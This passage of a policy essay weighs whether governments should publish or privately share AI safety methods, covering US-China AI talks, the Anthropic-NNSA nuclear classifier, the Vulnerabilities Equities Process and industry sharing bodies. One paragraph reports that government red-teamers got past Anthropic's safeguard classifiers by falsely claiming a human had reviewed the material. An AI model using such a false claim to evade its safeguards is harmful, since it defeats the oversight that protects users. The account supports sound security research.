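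AI safety methods can be easier to pass on than warhead locks because a published method often comes with code. A foreign team can run it without meeting the people who wrote it, as the researchers in Dhaka did with the British data. But a method for one secret model is more like the later locks, because engineers explaining how they made a targeting system reliable, for example, may have to describe its sensors, training data and failures.

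A rival might suspect that a donated AI safety tool contained a backdoor, much as Pakistan feared a hidden switch. Publishing the tool helps, because the rival and everyone else can inspect the code. A government that wants a suspicious rival to use its method may therefore do better to publish it than to hand it over in private.

### Private capabilities and public alignment

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that states publish their alignment methods but keep secret the work that makes models more powerful. Governments would release code, training procedures, benchmarks and red-teaming results. An independent body like NIST would decide what counts as an alignment improvement, and international inspectors would check compliance.

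In the essay's example, the United States discovers a better way to detect deceptive output. If it classifies the method, rivals keep using less safe methods and the risk that somebody loses control of an AI stays the same. If it publishes the method, it keeps its lead in capability and rivals' systems become safer. Publication therefore "costs nothing strategically", according to the essay. This amounts to setting $A$ to zero in the sharing inequality, so any reduction in the risk at home justifies sharing.

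The essay concedes that sharing alignment research can have a downside. It accepts that RLHF improves both alignment and capability, and suggests that governments remove the details that help capability before sharing such methods. Where that is impossible, it would accept "a small capability cost". This position is reasonable, but it replaces a claim about all alignment research with a judgement about each method, which officials already have to make.

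The essay also claims that alignment methods "don't help you win wars or build better products". But RLHF does improve products, and the claim about war is doubtful because armies want reliable weapons. The claim is more plausible for the tools the essay lists as nearly pure alignment, such as interpretability and monitoring, though even those could help an army decide which systems to trust. Red-teaming results fit poorly on that list because they can show an attacker how to break a system in use, even though they may do nothing for a rival's capabilities.

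Getting governments to agree would also be difficult. The essay says that state agencies "won't voluntarily" publish, and relies on Congress, inspectors general and the Freedom of Information Act to make them. None of these could make the Chinese military publish anything, and the events of 2026 suggest that disclosure would be hard to force even in the United States. The White House withheld all 60 pages that Protect Democracy had requested about its review framework, and officials told NIST's testing unit to stop publishing assessments. An independent body would need more protection from the White House than that unit had.

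If the inequality holds for a particular method, a state gains by publishing that method even if its rival publishes nothing in return. The essay's proposal works best as a default for methods developed on public models, where officials would have to explain why a particular method should stay secret.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

In the arguments so far, openness helps the rival and may also benefit the state that shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy endangers the country that practises it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can match the best people at any intellectual task.

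Kokotajlo expects that the first developer to build AGI will by default hide it for some months and use it to speed up the next round of research. Only a few teams, their managers and perhaps some officials would know what the latest systems could do. He thinks this is dangerous for two reasons. A small, overworked group would have to solve alignment without most of the world's experts to help or point out mistakes. The same few people would also control an enormously powerful system, and nobody outside could check what they did with it.

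His first reason adds a benefit to the home state's side of the inequality. If outside scrutiny lowers the expected harm from accidents in the home state's own AI by $D$, the condition becomes

$$u\,(p_0 - p_1)\,H + D > A$$

Suppose a domestic accident would cost 1 trillion dollars and outside experts would reduce its probability by half a percentage point. Then $D$ is 5 billion dollars, and the government should publish any method that costs it less than 9 billion in lost advantage, up from 4 billion without $D$. The government gets this benefit even if the rival distrusts the method and never uses it, or uses it and takes more risks as a result.

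A defender of secrecy could answer that a secret lead gives the leader time to work on safety. The racing models partly support this, since a bigger lead lets the leader be safer. But the argument holds only if the leader uses the time for safety, and people outside the project cannot tell whether it has.

The racing models also raise a difficulty for Kokotajlo. If a government reveals how close it is to AGI, a rival that learns it is only slightly behind may start to cut corners. Publishing the project's safety methods would reveal less about its progress and still bring much of the scrutiny he wants, though not all of it, because outsiders who have never seen the model cannot tell whether a method works on it. Publishing methods would also do little about the concentration of power, since citizens cannot object to how somebody uses a powerful system unless they know it exists.

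### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk. In September 2026 the two governments held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, during a round of talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (24 September 2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue.

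Later that week President Trump and President Xi met in Washington, and their governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology.

Unlike a safety method, an incident channel does little to prevent an accident, but it could reduce the harm afterwards. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, gives the example of one country's AI agents getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A warning about such an incident reveals little about how to build AI, so a selfish government would lose little advantage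 by sending it and has good reason to do so.

Whether the channel can do this depends on details that neither government had published by mid-November. One investor asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also left out what would happen after an alert.

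The dialogue comes closer to sharing safety knowledge. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but he did not say which ones. The June executive order made part of the American testing process secret, so American officials would presumably have to leave that part out. If they shared only published guidance, such as NIST's draft on uplift, China would get nothing it could not already download, though talking to the testers might help its officials use the guidance. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, suggests that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

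Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. No written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

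TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military agreement. The agreement is a promise about how to use AI, and the two governments can keep it without sharing research.

Both governments were still competing as hard as before. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who believes that will give a lot of weight to any advantage that sharing a method might give away.

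The governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November. Public accounts of the talks before that date described a channel that had no published rules yet, an unwritten promise about military decisions, and a plan to compare testing practices. The accounts did not mention either country giving the other a safety method.

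## Releasing part of the work

A government that does not want to publish a safety result in full can still release part of it, show it to a few people or publish it later.

| Arrangement | What comes out | Who gets it | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method without sensitive data | Mathematics, code, harmless examples | Everyone | When the paper is ready | The agency that holds the data |
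| Unclassified summary | Main conclusions | Everyone | With the classified report or later | The agency that wrote the report |
| Delayed release | The whole result | Everyone | On a date fixed in advance | The agency that sets the date |
| Affected developers first | The flaw and how to reproduce it | The developer, then the public | At once for the developer, after repair for others | Whoever found the flaw |
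| Cleared outside reviewers | Everything | A few people with clearances | Ideally before anyone relies on the result | The agency that picks the reviewers |
| Exchange among allies | Whatever the agreement covers | Allied governments | Continuously | Each government |
| Publication as a grant term | Everything, with stated exceptions | Everyone | When the work is finished | The funder beforehand, then the researchers |

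Publishing a method without the data does not help if officials think the method itself is dangerous. Readers also have to take the results on trust, and without the test data they can't tell whether the method would fail on other models, as some of TrojAI's detectors did.

An unclassified summary can warn developers of a danger but leave out the details they need to act on it. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, published test results that identified models only by colour, so customers could learn that some safeguards were weak but not whose. An agency also chooses what to summarise, and may pick work that makes it look good.

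Delay costs little if it is short. Suppose a safety result loses half its usefulness to other developers every $h$ years, as newer methods replace it. After a delay of $d$ years, the share of its usefulness that remains is

$$2^{-d/h}$$

If $h$ is one year, which is only a guess, a six-month delay leaves 71%, a three-year delay leaves 12.5%, and the ten-year default for American classification leaves about 0.1%. The agency can also extend a fixed date, so the arrangement is stronger if the result is released automatically unless a senior official gives written reasons for withholding it.

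Government testers of AI have followed the usual practice of telling the affected developer first. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and UK government testers attacked the classifiers that guard its models. They found, for example, that they could get past a classifier entirely by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. Anthropic repaired the weaknesses and published a general description.

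Giving a developer advance notice of a flaw can fail if the developer does nothing or if no repair exists. It is also unclear whom to tell when one jailbreak works on many companies' models, and a small foreign developer could easily be told last. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of software flaws, observed in May that government institutes were setting the rules on advance notice by precedent, mostly without advice from people who run disclosure programmes.

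Cleared reviewers can catch errors in secret work, but their review doesn't give other developers the method. An agency may also choose reviewers who are unlikely to embarrass it, and the reviewers can't appeal to the public if the agency ignores them. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests a similar arrangement for companies, in which auditors would sign nondisclosure agreements, see all of a company's safety research and certify whether the company was open enough about the important parts.

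Sharing a result only among allies makes it a club good, available to members but not to outsiders. Guest and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes could share findings with one another that might also help someone build a more dangerous model. The members can check one another's work, but governments that share secrets usually forbid the recipient to pass them on without permission. A British official who received an American method might therefore be unable to give it to a British company.

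When a grant makes publication the default, the funder decides to allow publication before anyone knows the result, so it can't suppress a finding just because it is embarrassing. DARPA's terms for AI Quantified came close to this, but DARPA kept the power to decide which projects counted as fundamental research. A funder can still send its sensitive questions to a contractor under different terms. Researchers may also not write up unsuccessful work, though reading about it would save other laboratories time.

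### The nuclear-query classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, combined several of these arrangements. Anthropic wanted to know whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but it lacked the secret knowledge needed to judge their answers, so NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

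Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains what they did next:

1. After a year of testing, NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation concerned weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to give the list to Anthropic.
2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign.
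3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial conversations from NNSA's example prompts and ran the classifier on them.
4. NNSA checked the labels and suggested changes, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

The artificial conversations let NNSA keep its secrets and Anthropic protect its users' data. In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all the conversations correctly.

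These figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful, since missing 5.2% of the harmful ones produced an overall error of 3.8%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, only about 80 were benign, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of benign conversations would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of them.

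The false-alarm rate matters because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations along with 9 or 10 dangerous ones. Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on some real traffic. During heavy news from the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

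Anthropic published the procedure and the overall results. Its account omits NNSA's indicators, the test conversations, and what NNSA learned about Claude's nuclear abilities. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that any AI developer could build a similar safeguard in partnership with NNSA. A French company might ask its own government's weapons experts for a similar list of indicators. A developer in Bangladesh would have no such experts to ask, and could learn from the published account how to build a classifier but not what the classifier should look for.

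There is little public evidence that other companies have used the method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) links to Anthropic's account as an example of a possible safeguard but mentions no other developer that has adopted it. The nuclear experts consulted for the report thought secrecy was still a significant barrier for AI companies. Without realistic information about threats, a company can struggle to design a test or decide which scores should cause concern.

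To get around this, the Forum's workshops examined whether a model could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a civilian facility, rather than whether it could help design a bomb. The Forum hopes to develop tests for these dangers that need no classified information. Such tests would be easier to share abroad, but they would not measure whether a model could help with the weapon itself.

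Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, doubts that the classifier achieves much. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" because a model that never had access to nuclear secrets could not reveal them. A defender could answer that a model might still help by assembling public facts, one of the abilities that worried the Forum's experts. Outsiders can't settle the argument without NNSA's unpublished test results.

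The partnership also depended on politics. According to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), the Energy Department confirmed in March that it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. President Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits. A developer that relies on a government's private help can lose that help in a dispute over something else, but it would still have access to a published paper.

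### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American agencies already have a formal way to decide whether to disclose one kind of dangerous knowledge, flaws in widely used software. If the National Security Agency finds a flaw, it can tell the maker, who repairs it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to spy on foreign computers. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (an "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome) makes agencies weigh the two choices together.

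Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a new software flaw submits it for review, and other agencies say whether they have an interest in it. If the agencies can't agree on whether to disclose it, a board decides. The board's members come from civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury as well as from the military and intelligence agencies. They consider how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. They also consider the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If they keep the flaw secret, they reconsider that decision every year.

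Little information is public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) told Congress in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten of these came from reconsidering submissions from earlier years, so the repeated reviews do sometimes lead to disclosure. ODNI listed how many of the flaws their makers had repaired as "unknown".

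Like many unclassified summaries of classified reports, the appendix omits context that readers need. It gives the number of flaws disclosed, 39, but not the number kept secret, so readers can't tell whether the government disclosed most of them or very few. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that agencies can exclude some flaws from review. The law required public appendices going back to 2018, but ODNI had released only this one.

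Critics also cite a case from an earlier form of the process. The National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, and told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Hackers published the tool in April, and in May others used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and computers in about 150 countries. Many victims had not installed the patch. The United States had kept the flaw secret, but much of the harm fell on other countries, including its ally Britain.

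The process would suit some AI findings better than others. A jailbreak in one company's hosted model resembles a software flaw, because one company can receive the warning and try to fix the model for all its users. An intelligence agency might also want to keep a jailbreak in a Chinese model for its own use, and the process exists to settle that kind of conflict.

The process for disclosing software flaws is a poor fit for a method of detecting lies in AI models. Each developer would have to apply the method to its own models, so giving it to a single maker would not benefit everyone. A ministry can also usually go on using a lie detector that it has published, whereas a software flaw stops being useful for espionage soon after its maker repairs it. Because the ministry can usually both publish the method and use it, a review board should ask how much harm publication would do, and withhold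 the method only if that harm outweighed the benefit.

The board's members also represent American agencies, not foreign hospitals or developers, so although the board can consider foreign relations, it would tend to undercount benefits abroad. A similar board for AI would still improve on the decisions of 2026, when officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, with no known review of each one. It would work better than the original if the government had to publish the number of findings it withheld, and if each decision to withhold one expired unless the board renewed it.

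### Exchanges between governments

The British and American institutes have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing. According to Transformer, the British institute has been better at this work. Little is public about what each gives the other. Public accounts of the June 2026 halt don't reveal whether CAISI could still show its unpublished assessments to British colleagues. If it could, Britain had access to knowledge that Canada, for example, might not have had.

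A wider network of AI institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India were not among the founders, and Kenya was the only African member. The members have since dropped "safety" from the network's name. They have tested models together, for example to see whether safeguards work as well in Swahili or Telugu as in English, and have published the results. Countries outside the network can use those results, but they had no say in which languages or dangers the members tested.

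### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum has six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are party to its agreement on sharing information, according to Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, which the Forum's director gave to a congressional committee in June. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

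- Flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats, such as people who try to break into a model or steal it.
- Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or acting autonomously.

The list does not include methods for making models safer, but in February 2026 the Forum announced that members had exchanged "enhanced safety protocols" and collections of jailbreaks, so they do seem to share some defensive knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026) also describes joint work on handling prompts that could serve either research or an attack, including datasets for testing models. The Forum is describing its own success, and it gives no figures for how much members have shared or how many flaws they have repaired as a result.

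The Forum considers some of its material too sensitive to publish. It plans to try sharing that material with other frontier developers, which could extend the group beyond its six American members. For now the group excludes universities, xAI, the French developer Mistral and every Chinese company.

Meserole told Congress that companies needed clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allowed them to share. A company that wants to warn a foreign competitor may hold back because its lawyers are unsure whether the warning is legal, even if no official has objected. He also asked the government to clarify when it might have to disclose information that companies had given it voluntarily. A company may tell officials less if it expects a journalist to obtain the details, but the public has an interest in knowing what officials were told.

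Chinese companies are unlikely to join soon. Meserole warned that foreign rivals could train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, copying the abilities without the safeguards. That risk is a stronger reason to keep model outputs from rivals than to withhold a method for adding safeguards to the copies.

### GOLD EAGLE

GOLD EAGLE deals with flaws in ordinary software, many of which AI can now find, rather than flaws in AI models. The June executive order, as quoted in McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*, requires the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute repairs. Companies take part voluntarily. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and it was already working when officials announced it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils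 AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

The White House (2026) described the participants as American critical infrastructure companies and open-source software partners, and mentioned no foreign government or company. Foreigners may still benefit, because anyone can install a patch to open-source software. But they may hear about it later than American companies do, and attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. A bank in Nairobi that installs the patch a week late could be in more danger during that week than before the patch came out.

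Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* notes that the order also required the Treasury to consult the director of the National Security Agency, among others. The agency has defensive duties but also uses software flaws for espionage. A foreign software maker would want to know whether an agency may keep a flaw that the company reports to GOLD EAGLE, and whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would apply, but the White House's launch statement does not explain either.

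| Exchange | Known members | What they share | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | The two governments | Research and model testing | Other governments, unless one of the two shares with them |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its founding | Testing methods and joint tests | China, India and most poorer countries at its founding |
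| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers and universities |
| GOLD EAGLE | US agencies, American infrastructure companies and unnamed open-source partners | Software flaws and repairs | Foreign governments and companies, as far as is publicly known |
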